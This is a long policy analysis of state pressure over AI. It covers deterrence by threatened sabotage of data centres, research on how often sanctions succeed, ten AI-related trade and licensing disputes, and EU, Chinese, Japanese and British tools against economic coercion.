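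The expected loss from attacking now is *C* + 0.2 × 0.2 × 100, or *C* + 4. If the government waits and attacks only if the project proves dangerous, the expected loss is 0.2 × (*C* + 0.6 × 100), or 0.2*C* + 12. Attacking now is therefore better when *C* is below 10. But if an attack in two years would still have a 0.8 probability of working, the expected loss from waiting falls to 0.2*C* + 4, which is always less than the loss from attacking now.

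In this example, the government has an incentive to strike early because it expects the target to become harder to hit. That helps explain why Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. The example also assumes that the government will be able to tell in two years whether the project is dangerous. If it can't see inside the project, it has less reason to wait.

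The war in the Gulf makes such an agreement harder to reach. Iran has already bombed two of the UAE's data centres, so the UAE has an obvious reason to bury or scatter them. Chinese officials could see those measures as protection for an American bid for superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to keep an attack limited. States would make the steps of escalation clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They would build large data centres far from cities and improve their cyberattacks so that they do not need missiles. They would also stop chip smuggling, to keep the most dangerous projects away from less predictable governments.

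These measures reduce the risk of misunderstanding, but a government that understands an attack may still retaliate. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among the catastrophes that could result from a race to build AI that matches the best humans at every mental task. They think such a war is especially plausible if the leading country cannot credibly promise not to use the AI to dominate others. Even so, they regard carefully designed deterrence as a possible alternative to racing.

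History gives some reason to doubt that a nuclear power would attack another's AI projects. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as evidence that fear can drive states towards preventive action. But the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Iran's strikes show that data centres are fragile, but not that China or the United States would bomb the other's, because Iran was already at war and hit small neighbours without nuclear weapons.

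### Sabotage as a stage on the way to a halt

Barnett and Scher describe a similar standoff, which they call *Threat of Sabotage*, as one of four ways that countries might respond to advanced AI. They judge it unstable unless states can see each other's projects and are able to disrupt them. Both conditions probably hold while leading models need many thousands of advanced chips, but they could stop holding if developers need fewer. Their ratings of the four scenarios are judgements, not measurements:

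| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated international halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They prefer the halt, under which countries would first work together to build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary pause unrealistic, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could check compliance. They also think a treaty would fail without the threat of force behind it. The two proposals still overlap, since both groups see a standoff as temporary and hope it leads to inspections.

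They disagree mainly about whether MAIM or a halt has to come first. If it takes a threat of sabotage to get governments to negotiate, the halt Barnett and Scher propose may need a period of MAIM before it. If the threat instead leads governments to hide and fortify their projects, that period would make a halt harder to verify.

### A declared American policy

The national deterrence strategy at the top of Gekker and colleagues' importance ranking is meant instead to protect AI from theft and sabotage through clear government policies. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security testing, but their examples of recommendations that could benefit the company do not include this strategy.

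MAIM requires the largest AI projects to remain vulnerable to rival states, while this kind of strategy is meant to make them safer. Washington could try to combine the two by protecting everyday services and existing models while accepting inspection of its most ambitious projects. It would have more trouble persuading Beijing that sabotage deserves punishment if it were openly preparing to sabotage Chinese projects.

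The government would also have to specify which acts a declared policy would punish. A threat to retaliate for every theft would not be believable, because theft is common and the United States also spies on foreign companies and officials. A threat limited to serious sabotage is easier to believe, but the government would still need to show who was responsible, and covert sabotage may look like an ordinary technical failure.

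Washington would have to decide whether the policy covers American data centres abroad. Promising to defend those in the Gulf would commit it to respond to attacks on buildings less than 200 miles from Iran, while excluding them would show enemies where they could destroy American computing power at the lowest risk.

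## How often pressure works

Threats to sabotage AI programmes are too new to have a track record, but economic pressure has a long one. Researchers who have counted past cases report success rates from about 4% to 56%. They disagree partly about what happened, but more about what counts as a case or a success.

### The dispute over sanctions

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) has the best-known count. It covers 174 episodes between 1914 and 2000 in which governments used or threatened sanctions for foreign policy goals. Some episodes had several targets or goals, so there are 204 observations.

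They scored each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the coercer got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A case therefore counts if the coercer partly reached its goal and sanctions made a modest contribution (3 × 3 = 9), but not if the coercer got everything it wanted mainly for other reasons (4 × 2 = 8). By this rule, 70 of the 204 observations, or 34%, were successes. The success rate was 51% for modest demands, such as the release of a political prisoner, and about 30% for regime change or other major policy changes.

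In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined an earlier edition, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted five of the 40, or about 4% of all cases. He attributed 18 of the others to direct or indirect force, and in eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concession. He judged that six were not economic sanctions and that three were indeterminate. He argues that nationalism makes people willing to bear considerable hardship, and that governments can find substitutes or shift the burden onto their opponents.

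Hufbauer and colleagues counted sanctions as successful if they helped, while Pape counted them only if they worked without military force. Pape most often rejected a success because force had been used, but that reason would seldom apply to AI, since force has played little part in most disputes over it. His check on whether the target actually conceded is more useful, because a coercer may announce a victory when the other side has only promised to talk.

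Pape also leaves out what he calls trade wars, in which a state uses economic threats to get better terms of trade. By his definition, an American threat against China over human rights is a sanction, but one over copyright is part of a trade war. He accepts that pressure can be useful in purely economic disputes. A demand to drop a digital services tax would count as part of a trade war. A demand to weaken an AI safety rule is harder to classify, since the rule affects both foreign companies' costs and the public's safety. Neither 34% nor 4% is therefore a good forecast of how often pressure will work in AI disputes.

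### Threats that worked before anyone carried them out

Counting only the punishments that took effect can understate how often pressure works, because a target that expects to give in has good reason to do so before the punishment starts. Suppose a government makes 100 threats and 40 targets quietly give in. The government carries out the other 60 threats, and 15 of those targets then give in. The success rate among the threats carried out is 25%, but the rate among all threats is 55%.

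To study this problem, Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005*, collected threats as well as sanctions. Their data, known as TIES, contain 1,412 cases, of which 845 led to sanctions and 567 ended with only a threat. Nearly half are pure trade disputes, which makes TIES closer than the older data to tariff fights over digital rules. The success rate depends heavily on the definition:

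| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives in, fully or partly | 384 | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| The target gives in or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 576 | 40.8% | 56% |
| The coercer achieves more of its goals than the target does | 454 | 32.2% | 44% |

Under the loosest definition, 262 of the 576 successes came before the coercer had imposed sanctions. The other 314 came from the 845 cases with sanctions, a success rate of 37%, compared with 41% for all cases. Including successful threats therefore raises the rate, but by much less than in the invented example. One reason is that coercers often drop their threats. More than half of the 567 cases that never went beyond a threat have no recorded concession or settlement. These figures count unknown outcomes as failures, so the real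 gap could be larger or smaller.

The New York Times (2022) reported that, in the Global Sanctions Database, those imposing sanctions completely achieved about 35% of their aims. The database leaves out threats that never led to sanctions. In *Sanction threats*, Morgan (2025) concludes that sanctions look much more useful when researchers count threats too.

Even TIES can't include a government that expected trouble and so never drafted a rule, because no threat was made. This omission may matter a great deal for AI, where many countries are still deciding whether to legislate.

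The opposite error is to credit pressure with a change that would have happened anyway. Suppose 20 of the 55 targets that gave in had already decided to drop their rules because local companies complained. Pressure then changed the outcome in only 35 cases, although the coercer can claim all 55. This error makes pressure look more effective than it is, and there is no reason to expect it to cancel out the underestimate that comes from counting only imposed measures.

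### Studies of Chinese pressure

General sanctions datasets miss much of China's economic coercion. Zhang and Shanks (2025), in *Measuring Chinese economic sanctions 1949–2020*, found 135 episodes in which China was the coercer, and more than 70% of the cases in their collection were missing from earlier datasets. *Just Do It* (2024), a study of sanctions between 1990 and 2023, found that Beijing did not officially acknowledge 87% of the sanctions it carried out and rarely threatened them first, which helps explain the gap. When Beijing closed the Mongolian border for two days in 2002 over a visit by the Dalai Lama, it blamed "technical issues" for the halted trains. Denial makes it harder for the target to complain to the World Trade Organization, and for anyone to count cases or work out what Beijing wanted.

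Most studies of the cases that became public find few concessions. The Diplomat's *Time to Rethink Narratives on China's Economic Coercion* (2023) cites an article from Australia's Lowy Institute that found little evidence of meaningful political concessions, and says a study of eight cases since 2010 was even more emphatic. That study, CSIS's *Deny, Deflect, Deter*, advises the United States to keep Chinese coercion "in perspective" because the coercion also gives Washington opportunities. In January 2026, RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, expected Japan to be the next country to refuse to make concessions, in a dispute over Japan's statements on Taiwan.

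Companies give in to pressure more often than governments do. USIP's *Does China's Coercive Economic Statecraft Actually Work* (2023) found little evidence of governments changing policy, but noted that many Western firms quietly give in. Managers answer to shareholders who want access to the Chinese market, and they rarely face voters who would punish them for backing down.

Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, scored 82 countries on 17 signs of Chinese pressure and 21 signs of policies that suit Beijing. The Diplomat's *Data Shows China's Coercive Diplomacy Isn't Working* (2023) reports almost no correlation between the two (−0.01). But this test has the same selection problem as the sanctions counts. A country that does what Beijing wants from the start scores high on friendly policies and low on pressure, which hides any effect that fear had on its choice. For example, South Africa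 and Russia kept the Dalai Lama out without China having to impose any sanctions, according to the article.

### Ten cases involving AI

No dataset covers pressure on AI rules, compute providers and national AI programmes. The table below compares ten of the better-documented disputes. Confidence that pressure caused a concession is high where the concession was part of a bargain or met a clear demand, and had no strong domestic cause, and low where the target had good reasons of its own to act.

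| Coercer and target | Demand | Lever | Response | Result so far | Confidence that pressure caused a concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and the EU | Weaken the DMA and DSA (digital rules) | Steel and aluminium tariffs | Refused | Both laws remain in force | No concession |
| US and the EU | Less regulation, including of AI | Broad tariff threats | Postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties | New start dates in 2027 and 2028 | Low |
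| US and six smaller economies | No discriminatory digital taxes or rules | Tariffs | Signed | Clauses not in force in early 2026 | High |
| US and Brazil | Changes on six subjects, including digital trade | 25% tariff | Refused | Tariff in force | No concession |
| US government and Colorado | Drop a law on AI discrimination | Lawsuit and threat to grants | Passed a weaker law | Weaker law stands | Moderate |
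| US and G42 (UAE) | Remove Chinese equipment | Chip licences | Complied | Licence for some of the chips it wanted | High |
| US and the Netherlands | Tighter limits on chipmaking tools for China | Diplomatic pressure, then a bill to extend US jurisdiction | Agreed in 2019 and 2023, refused in 2026 | Earlier limits remain | High for 2019, moderate for 2023 |
| China and the US | Relief from export restrictions | Controls on rare earths | Delayed the Affiliates Rule | Truce until 10 January 2027 | High |
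| Pentagon and Anthropic | Lift the last two limits on military use | Blacklisting | Refused and sued | Split court rulings | No concession |
| US Commerce Department and Anthropic | Repair or withdraw two models | Export licence requirement | Withdrew them, then tightened safeguards | Fable 5 back after 19 days | High |

The target made some concession in seven of the ten disputes, but the evidence that pressure caused it is strong in only five. Neither figure is a general success rate, because the sample favours disputes that were well documented because they involved famous companies, angry presidents or court cases. It leaves out pressure that went unrecorded, such as a private phone call that stopped a draft law.

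The concession rate also depends on how one divides the cases. The six smaller economies signed nearly identical clauses with the same government. Counting them as six cases instead of one would raise the rate from 70% to 80% (12 concessions in 15 cases) without adding any information. The same problem affects large datasets such as TIES, where 71 of the 186 non-trade cases that began between 2000 and 2005 come from a single American campaign pressing governments to exempt Americans from prosecution at the International Criminal Court.

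Many of the results in the table may change, because most of the disputes began in 2025 or 2026. Half of the TIES cases with a known end date were over within a year, but a quarter lasted more than 2.7 years.

The confidence ratings are judgements too. When Morgan and colleagues asked people to rate outcomes on a ten-point scale, one rater might give a coercer an 8 and another a 4. The raters usually agreed on which side had done better, so broad categories are more reliable than fine scores. A better test of American pressure than any single dispute would compare similar AI bills in states that stood to lose large federal grants and states that stood to lose little. If bills failed more often in the first group, after allowing for which party was in power, that would be evidence that the pressure worked.

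### Small and large economies

The table fits the common view that small economies give in and large ones resist. CSIS notes that Indonesia, at about $1.4 trillion, was the largest economy to accept the binding digital clauses. The EU and Brazil refused the demands that mattered most to them.

Size may not be the cause, however, because Hufbauer and colleagues found little connection between success and the relative size of the two economies. In their median case, the coercer's economy was about 105 times larger than the target's, so their data provide little evidence about a target as large as the EU. But even when the coercer's economy was no more than ten times larger, the odds of success hardly differed.

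Whether a target concedes may depend more on what it would have to give up than on how much harm it faces. The small economies faced a large harm, but many also had little to give up because they had no digital laws planned, while Brazil had a bill and court rulings to defend. A fair test would need a small country with a popular AI law, or a large one with no digital rules to defend.

How well pressure works also depends on what the target country exports. The Diplomat's *China's Coercion Is Most Effective Against Poorer Countries* (2023) argues that Beijing has more leverage over Mongolia, which sells it raw materials that other countries can supply, than over the United States, which sells it critical technology. By the same reasoning, the Netherlands has more bargaining power than its size suggests because it is home to ASML. The article adds that independent media can turn the public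 against a foreign coercer, while a government that controls the media can hide the pressure.

Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases between countries with cordial relations and 19% of those between antagonists. Friendly countries trade more with the country imposing sanctions, receive more help from it and are less afraid that a concession will weaken them in a future conflict. This may help explain why the Dutch, who depend on the United States for their defence, accepted its first demands on chipmaking tools. But Hufbauer and colleagues also warn coercers to value their alliances, since repeated pressure could use up the goodwill that makes friends comply.

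Sanctions are also more likely to work when they cost the target more. Leaving out the extreme case of Iraq, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national income, compared with 1.6% for failed ones. Brazil's exports to the United States are worth only about 2% of its economy, and many of them were exempt from the new tariff, so its refusal is not surprising on this measure.

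A coercer can sometimes treat a large economy as several small ones by pressuring its members separately. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper from a European trade research group, draws on 27 public episodes of coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest episode involved only seven members, and 12 members appear in none. For example, when Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in 2021, China asked multinational firms to cut ties only with Lithuania.

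### Repeated demands and concessions that last

The clearest concessions in the table followed narrow demands. G42 and Anthropic each knew what to change, while Brazil faced demands on six subjects at once. This fits the older data, in which pressure succeeded more often when its goals were modest. A target can still find a narrow demand unacceptable, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon's.

Giving in once often did not end the pressure. The Netherlands limited ASML's exports twice, then faced a third, larger demand, which it rejected. Malaysia introduced permits for re-exporting American chips, and Washington later imposed new licence requirements there anyway. Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of its revenue from one chip in China, and the share for a better chip was 25%. A concession to one country may also lead to stricter terms for the next. CSIS notes that American negotiators seem to have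 tightened the wording of later deals after Malaysia won its public-interest reservation.

These examples show that studies ending at the first concession can miss most of what the target eventually gives up. They don't prove that refusing is the better policy. The technology and its risks also changed between demands, so Washington might have asked for more even if its first request had failed.

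Most of the concessions are easy to reverse. Washington can bring back the Affiliates Rule, and Colorado can pass a stricter law. G42's sale of its Chinese shares and removal of Chinese equipment will be harder to undo, as will the factories TSMC is building in Arizona, to the extent that tariffs caused them. A government that only wants to get through a difficult year has reason to offer a delay, which is at most a partial success for a coercer that wants lasting change.

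### Measuring the backlash

A coercer can win a concession and still end up with less power. *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (Kilcrease, 2026) examines 20 cases of American economic pressure, including technology controls and tariffs against allies, chosen to cover different tools, periods and degrees of success. Kilcrease concludes that targets will inevitably adapt, and that if enough of them do, future American pressure will be less effective. Lost sales, replacement suppliers and spending on independence are rough signs of how far targets have adapted.

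Lost sales are the easiest effect to count. After the US government began requiring export licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company recorded a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supply orders it no longer expected to use. Nvidia's later losses in China were partly due to the Chinese government's own buying restrictions.

Replacement suppliers matter more in the long run, because a customer who has switched may never come back. Huawei's sales forecast and Nexperia's plan to move production out of China suggest this kind of switch, but companies don't always meet their forecasts or carry out their plans. It would be better to measure what share of their chips customers buy from the new supplier two or three years later, and whether they keep buying once the old one is available again. Some targets reroute their trade instead. Norway seems to have sent its salmon through Vietnam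 after China restricted imports of it in 2010.

Budgets show spending on independence, but it is hard to say how much of it pressure caused. China's national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The 2024 round, which followed the American controls of 2022, was about 69% larger than the 2019 round. But the 2019 round was already 47% larger than the first. That earlier growth may also partly reflect pressure, since the 2019 round followed the American blacklisting of Huawei. Counting the whole 344 billion yuan as backlash would overstate the effect of pressure, as would crediting tariffs with every delay to an AI law.

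Pressure can provoke a backlash even when it succeeds, as when China's rare-earth controls led to Western spending on new mines. China won its delay to the Affiliates Rule within weeks, but a new mine can take a decade to open. Any count made in the first year or two will therefore include most of the coercer's gains but leave out most of its losses.

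## Legal countermeasures and joint defence

A target can add to a coercer's losses by threatening to retaliate. It can also forbid its companies to obey foreign orders, or compensate people hurt by the pressure. In the model of threat and assurance, a target does better to give in when *K* < (*p* − *q*) × *H*, where *K* is what it loses by giving in, *H* is the threatened harm, and *p* and *q* are the chances of that harm if it refuses and if it gives in. A countermeasure therefore makes refusal easier if it raises *K* or lowers *H* or *p*. Raising *q* would also make refusal easier, but a target has little influence over *q* and would hardly want to raise it.

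### What the Anti-Coercion Instrument covers

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument (ACI) is the most detailed law of this kind. *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument*, from the transatlantic research organisation GMF, traces the idea to the first Trump administration's metal tariffs and its sanctions threats over a Russian gas pipeline. China's retaliation against Lithuania in 2021 then gave the EU its immediate reason to act. The ACI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675*, took effect on 27 December 2023.

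Under Article 2, economic coercion exists when a non-EU country "applies or threatens to apply" a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change, stop or avoid a particular act, and so interferes in the EU's or that state's legitimate sovereign choices. An "act" can be a position expressed by any EU or national agency, so a statement by an AI regulator would qualify. A "measure" can be an omission, so failing to issue a chip licence could also count.

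The ACI's definition of coercion still requires a purpose, so it probably would not cover the American order that cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026, which came with no known demand on European governments. It probably would not cover a visa ban on an official either, unless the ban affected trade or investment. A company's threat to withhold a product is also outside the ACI unless a government is behind it.

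The Commission and the Council, where national ministers meet, must consider how severe the measure is, whether it belongs to a pattern, and how far it intrudes on European sovereignty. They must also consider whether the other country has an internationally recognised concern, such as protecting human rights, and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the dispute. If the country has only threatened a measure, the threat must be credible.

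The Commission can open an examination itself or after a substantiated request, and the regulation doesn't limit who may make one. Companies, trade unions, member states and the European Parliament can all supply evidence. If talks fail, the possible responses include:

- tariffs and limits on imports or exports, including exports of goods already under export control
- exclusion from public contracts, or lower scores for bids
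- limits on services, including banking and insurance
- limits on foreign investment
- weaker protection for patents, copyrights and other intellectual property

A response may not exceed the injury to the EU. Where necessary, it can apply to companies established in Europe but owned by people from the coercing country. This matters for American technology firms, which sell to Europeans largely through European subsidiaries.

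The ACI is itself a tool of coercion in Pauly's sense, but it gives the other country an unusually strong assurance that complying will stop the pressure, because the Commission must suspend its response whenever that country suspends its coercion.

### A tariff threat against the AI Act

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 Washington opens a Section 301 investigation into the AI Act and threatens a 25% tariff on European machinery unless the Commission drops a case against an American model developer. The threat would fit the definition well, because it names a tariff and a decision by an EU institution. Washington would reply that the AI Act discriminates against American companies, and the Commission would have to address that argument in its examination.

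The table adds up the normal time limits, counting the Commission's assessment from the Council's finding.

| Stage | Who decides, and how | Normal limit | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | Commission | 4 months | 4 months |
| Finding of coercion | Council, by qualified majority | 8 weeks, or 10 with a delay | About 6.3 months |
| Talks, and assessment of whether to respond | Commission | 6 months, or longer if justified | About 12.3 months |
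| Adoption of a response | Commission, after a vote by a committee of member states | None set | 12.3 months plus the committee's time |
| Start of the response | Commission sets the date | 3 months after adoption, or later in special circumstances | 15.3 months plus the committee's time |

A *qualified majority* means at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. In this example, the Council would determine by 10 August 2027 that coercion had occurred. The Commission could adopt a response in February 2028, and it would apply by May.

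The EU could move much faster, since none of these periods is a minimum. If another country has only threatened coercion, the EU's response applies from the day that country carries out the threat, so the EU could prepare its own tariffs in advance. A Section 301 investigation can take a year, which would give the EU most of the time it needs if it started preparing at once. The EU would have far less warning of a higher US tariff on steel, because the US has already investigated steel.

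The Commission adopts the draft response if a qualified majority of the committee supports it, and can't adopt it if a qualified majority opposes it. If there is no qualified majority either way, the ACI forbids adoption at that stage. But under the EU's general committee rules, the Commission may then take the draft to an appeal committee and adopt it unless a qualified majority there votes against it. The ACI's preamble discourages the Commission from overriding the predominant view among member states, so this route is politically harder than the voting rules imply.

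### Why the EU has not used it

In January 2026 Trump threatened an additional 10% tariff on goods from eight European countries over Greenland, a Danish territory that he wanted to annex. The threat fit the ACI's definition of coercion very closely. President Macron planned to ask for the instrument's activation, according to Antena 3's *Macron vrea “activarea instrumentului anti-coerciție” al UE împotriva SUA*, and the European Parliament called on the Commission to use it. The EU did not activate it while negotiating, and Trump withdrew the tariff threat.

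The EU had never used the ACI by mid-November 2026, according to a *Politico* report carried by Mitk.am. In the Greenland dispute, the threat ended long before an ordinary examination could have finished. Talk of retaliation may also have helped end it, in which case the ACI worked without being activated. The outcome alone can't show whether it did, for the same reason that counts of sanctions miss threats that were never made.

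The broader obstacle is that pressure rarely hurts enough members at once. GTPO found that the directly targeted or particularly exposed members did not form a qualified majority in any of its 27 episodes. A finding against a coercer therefore needs votes from governments whose exporters are safe for the moment but might suffer in a trade war. In a dispute with the United States, many of them also have to weigh their need for American military protection.

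The ACI is meant to lower *p*. In the invented example of the AI law, a threat of 10 billion euros, with *p* at 0.4 and *q* at 0.1, could force the withdrawal of any law worth less than 3 billion. If fear of retaliation lowers *p* to 0.25, that limit falls to 1.5 billion. But if the coercer isn't deterred, *p* stays at 0.4, and a trade war that doubled the harm to 20 billion would raise the limit to 6 billion. Retaliation therefore protects a law only if the coercer expects it before acting, and coercers have less reason to expect it each time the EU leaves the ACI unused in a dispute.

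For that reason Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, wants member states to discuss in advance when they would use the ACI, including against the United States. Wolf (2026), in *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance*, goes further and recommends that the Commission be open about its planned responses and the limits of what the EU can withstand. Publishing the responses makes sense, but publishing the limits would tell a coercer how large a threat it needs to make.

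### Letting the Commission make the finding

In a November 2026 paper for the think tank GTPO, Lukas Schaupp proposes moving the formal finding of coercion from the Council to the Commission. The Commission would have to open an examination when published indicators were met, much as evidence of unfair pricing can lead to an anti-dumping case. Member states would keep control over any response. The Commission has not adopted the proposal.

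Schaupp reasons that an examination and a finding of coercion do not harm the other country, yet governments block them because they already fear the retaliation that might follow. Separating the finding from the decision on how to respond would let the EU name coercion early and debate the response later.

Fondation Robert Schuman's *Faire payer la coercition économique*, the French version of the paper, also calls for stronger financial solidarity among members so that the costs of retaliation fall fairly. Wolf similarly suggests compensating those hurt disproportionately by foreign measures. If one member expects to lose 4 billion euros and the others cover half, its *H* falls to 2 billion. The EU's total loss stays the same, but the member whose vote or resolve is most at risk has less reason to give in. The Commission has announced a solidarity mechanism, planned for December.

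There are good objections to both parts. Accusing another state of coercion is a serious diplomatic act even if no tariff follows, and the accused state may retaliate. This is one reason the regulation gave the Council the power to make the finding. If the Commission found coercion and the member states then refused to respond, the coercer would also have public proof that they were divided. Indicators based on trade data would miss threats that have not yet affected trade, and much of the pressure on AI rules consists of such threats.

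Compensation requires proof of what caused a loss, which can be hard to establish. A carmaker whose sales in China are already falling has an incentive to blame Beijing. Countries that pay into the fund might also object to covering losses caused by another government's foreign policy.

In the same week, Schaupp himself argued with Zurstrassen, in *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026), that against economic coercion "the real constraint is political, not technical". If so, a new procedure would lead the EU to find coercion more often, but the EU might still not respond.

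### The rival plan for a faster tool

France and Germany want to reverse the voting rule so that the Commission could act unless a qualified majority of members blocked it, under a proposal they made in October 2026. Today 13 undecided governments can stop the ACI by abstaining, which they could no longer do under the proposal.

The Commission planned to present a related tool on 9 December. Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said it would let the EU limit access to its market and would be neutral between countries. B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026) reports that the tool is expected to let Brussels act before an investigation is complete. It is mainly meant to deal with cheap Chinese imports, but Global Times' *EU reportedly nears new trade tool to restrict market access*, citing Bloomberg, reports that it could also block services. If so,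 the EU could use it in a dispute over digital rules.

Acting quickly also carries risks. Bernd Lange, who helped negotiate both laws that Brussels might amend, warned that one was designed to enforce World Trade Organization rulings, not to respond to emergencies, according to the Macedonian site Denar. Eyal (2026), in *Why a ‘killer switch’ to tackle Europe’s trade issues with China*, found no consensus on what a trade cut-off would mean in practice. Euronews reported in *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026) that China had already threatened to retaliate by early November.

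### Whether Europe would hurt itself more

The EU's most obvious leverage in an AI dispute is ASML, the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The Anti-Coercion Instrument (ACI) permits export restrictions, and without new machines American chip factories could not expand as planned. But the factories would keep running on the machines they have, so a sales ban would take months or years to do damage, while a ban on servicing would work faster.

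A broad ban on ASML exports to the United States would probably hurt the EU more than it would hurt the United States, at least in the first year. ASML builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and Washington could respond within days by refusing to export them. ASML would then be unable to supply its customers in Taiwan and South Korea either. European companies would also suffer from the resulting chip shortage, because Europe makes none of the most advanced AI processors.

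A general ban on American digital services would be a mistake, although they look like a more promising target because the United States sells more services to the EU than it buys. European hospitals, banks and ministries run on American cloud services, and many could not switch quickly. The regulation also discourages such a ban, because it requires the Commission to consider whether Europeans have other suppliers.

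Narrower measures would do less harm in Europe relative to the pressure they put on the United States. The EU could exclude American cloud companies from new public contracts while leaving existing ones alone, or restrict online advertising, where an interruption would not stop companies from paying their staff. IEP Bocconi's *Trade and Economic Coercion* summarises a November 2026 event at which the former trade commissioner Cecilia Malmström made a similar point about the 2018 steel dispute. She said the EU had chosen bourbon and Harley-Davidson motorcycles because tariffs on them sent a political signal in America at little cost to European consumers.

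These judgements are based on who can replace what, not on a full estimate of losses. Wolf's economic model and the one in WIFO's *The Anti-Coercion Instrument* both cover disputes with China. The WIFO paper, an Austrian study, found unintended side effects from countersanctions. Wolf warns that a coercer may accept economic losses on all sides for a political goal. The EU therefore can't assume it will win just because the other side loses more money.

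The best evidence that retaliation can work comes from China. Gehrke's *Stable Decoupling* argues that Beijing's rare-earth restrictions forced Washington to retreat from its 2025 tariff increases. ECFR's *Beijing hold’em* argues that Europe also has strong leverage but no strategy for when to use it, and recommends escalating in order to negotiate.

### Laws that forbid companies to obey

The EU's older *Blocking Statute* of 1996 instead works mainly through *K*. The EU adopted it against American sanctions on trade with Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids European companies from complying with listed foreign laws unless the Commission gives permission, stops European courts from enforcing foreign rulings based on those laws, and lets companies sue for their losses. A company that complies with listed American sanctions can therefore face a penalty at home, which raises its cost of giving in.

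The EU's blocking statute failed its largest test. In 2018 the EU extended it to cover the Iran sanctions that Trump had restored, but Total, Maersk and other large European companies pulled out of Iran anyway. Losing access to American customers and banks would have cost them far more than a fine at home, and national authorities rarely imposed one. A company could also say it was leaving for commercial reasons.

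In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled on a case between Iran's Bank Melli and Telekom Deutschland, which had cancelled the bank's phone contracts. It held that, under the EU's blocking statute, a company may have to prove that it did not drop a customer to comply with US sanctions. But judges must also consider whether forcing the company to keep the customer would cause it disproportionate losses. The ruling made the statute easier to enforce but did not remove companies' main reason to ignore it.

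The statute would be even weaker against chip controls. A European court can order a company to honour a contract, but it can't provide the American spare parts the company may need to do so. If the EU added the American chip rules to the statute's list, ASML could be fined in Europe for obeying them and penalised in the United States for breaking them.

China's versions are harsher. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies, and lets the victims sue. Wingtech's suit against Nexperia relies on this law. The government can also freeze the assets of people and organisations that help make or carry out such measures, and refuse them entry.

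New Chinese regulations from April go further, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles. The EU is considering requiring companies in key sectors to buy critical components from at least three suppliers, and under the regulations Beijing could punish companies that do business in China for complying. Chinese authorities have also ordered companies not to comply with an EU subsidy investigation into Nuctech, a maker of security scanners.

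These laws raise *K* for any company with a lot to lose in China, and the prospect of retaliation may lower *p* for the Chinese state. They frighten companies more than the Blocking Statute does because Beijing can also withhold licences, raw materials and customers, often without a public decision. But they have not stopped the main American chip controls, because a supplier that can't make anything without American technology will obey Washington first.

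### Japan's preparations and a British instrument

Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 aims at *H*. It lets the government support supplies of critical goods, including semiconductors, rare-earth magnets and cloud software. It also lets the government screen important equipment in networks such as electricity and telecommunications. The act funds research on sensitive technologies and keeps some patents secret. As passed, it contained no power to retaliate.

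In January 2026 China banned exports of a wide range of minerals and materials to Japan over the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan, and put dozens of Japanese companies on sanctions lists, according to ECFR. Japan's act was not designed to deter Beijing and did not do so. Its value depends on how long Japanese factories can keep working without Chinese materials. ECFR's *Tough trade* similarly argued in 2022 that an anti-coercion law alone would not be enough to protect Europe.

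Britain left the EU before the ACI existed, and some politicians and trade specialists have called for a British version. Ministers can already raise tariffs in a trade dispute, but such a law could also let them restrict services, public contracts and investment. It would lower *p* less than the ACI does, because Britain's economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's.

A law copied from the EU might also fail to cover the kind of pressure Britain has faced. When the United States paused the technology agreement in December 2025, it withheld future cooperation between governments but did not restrict trade. British officials would have struggled to show a measurable injury, and therefore to justify a proportionate response.

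### Retaliating together

Several medium-sized economies could together make a threat that none of them could make alone. In May 2023, the G7 agreed in Hiroshima to set up a platform to coordinate against economic coercion. Its members can share warnings and help a target find other buyers, which lowers *H*, or prepare a joint response, which lowers *p*. But the G7 cannot impose tariffs, and it works by consensus. It is of little use when the coercer is the United States, which is a member.

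In March 2026, Renew Europe, a liberal group in the European Parliament, proposed a pact between the EU, Japan, Canada and South Korea, without the United States. Members would promise to respond collectively if any of them faced aggressive tariffs, on the model of NATO's mutual defence clause. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports that a draft of the European Commission's 2027 work programme included plans to explore a "geoeconomic deterrence pact", though mainly to limit Chinese coercion.

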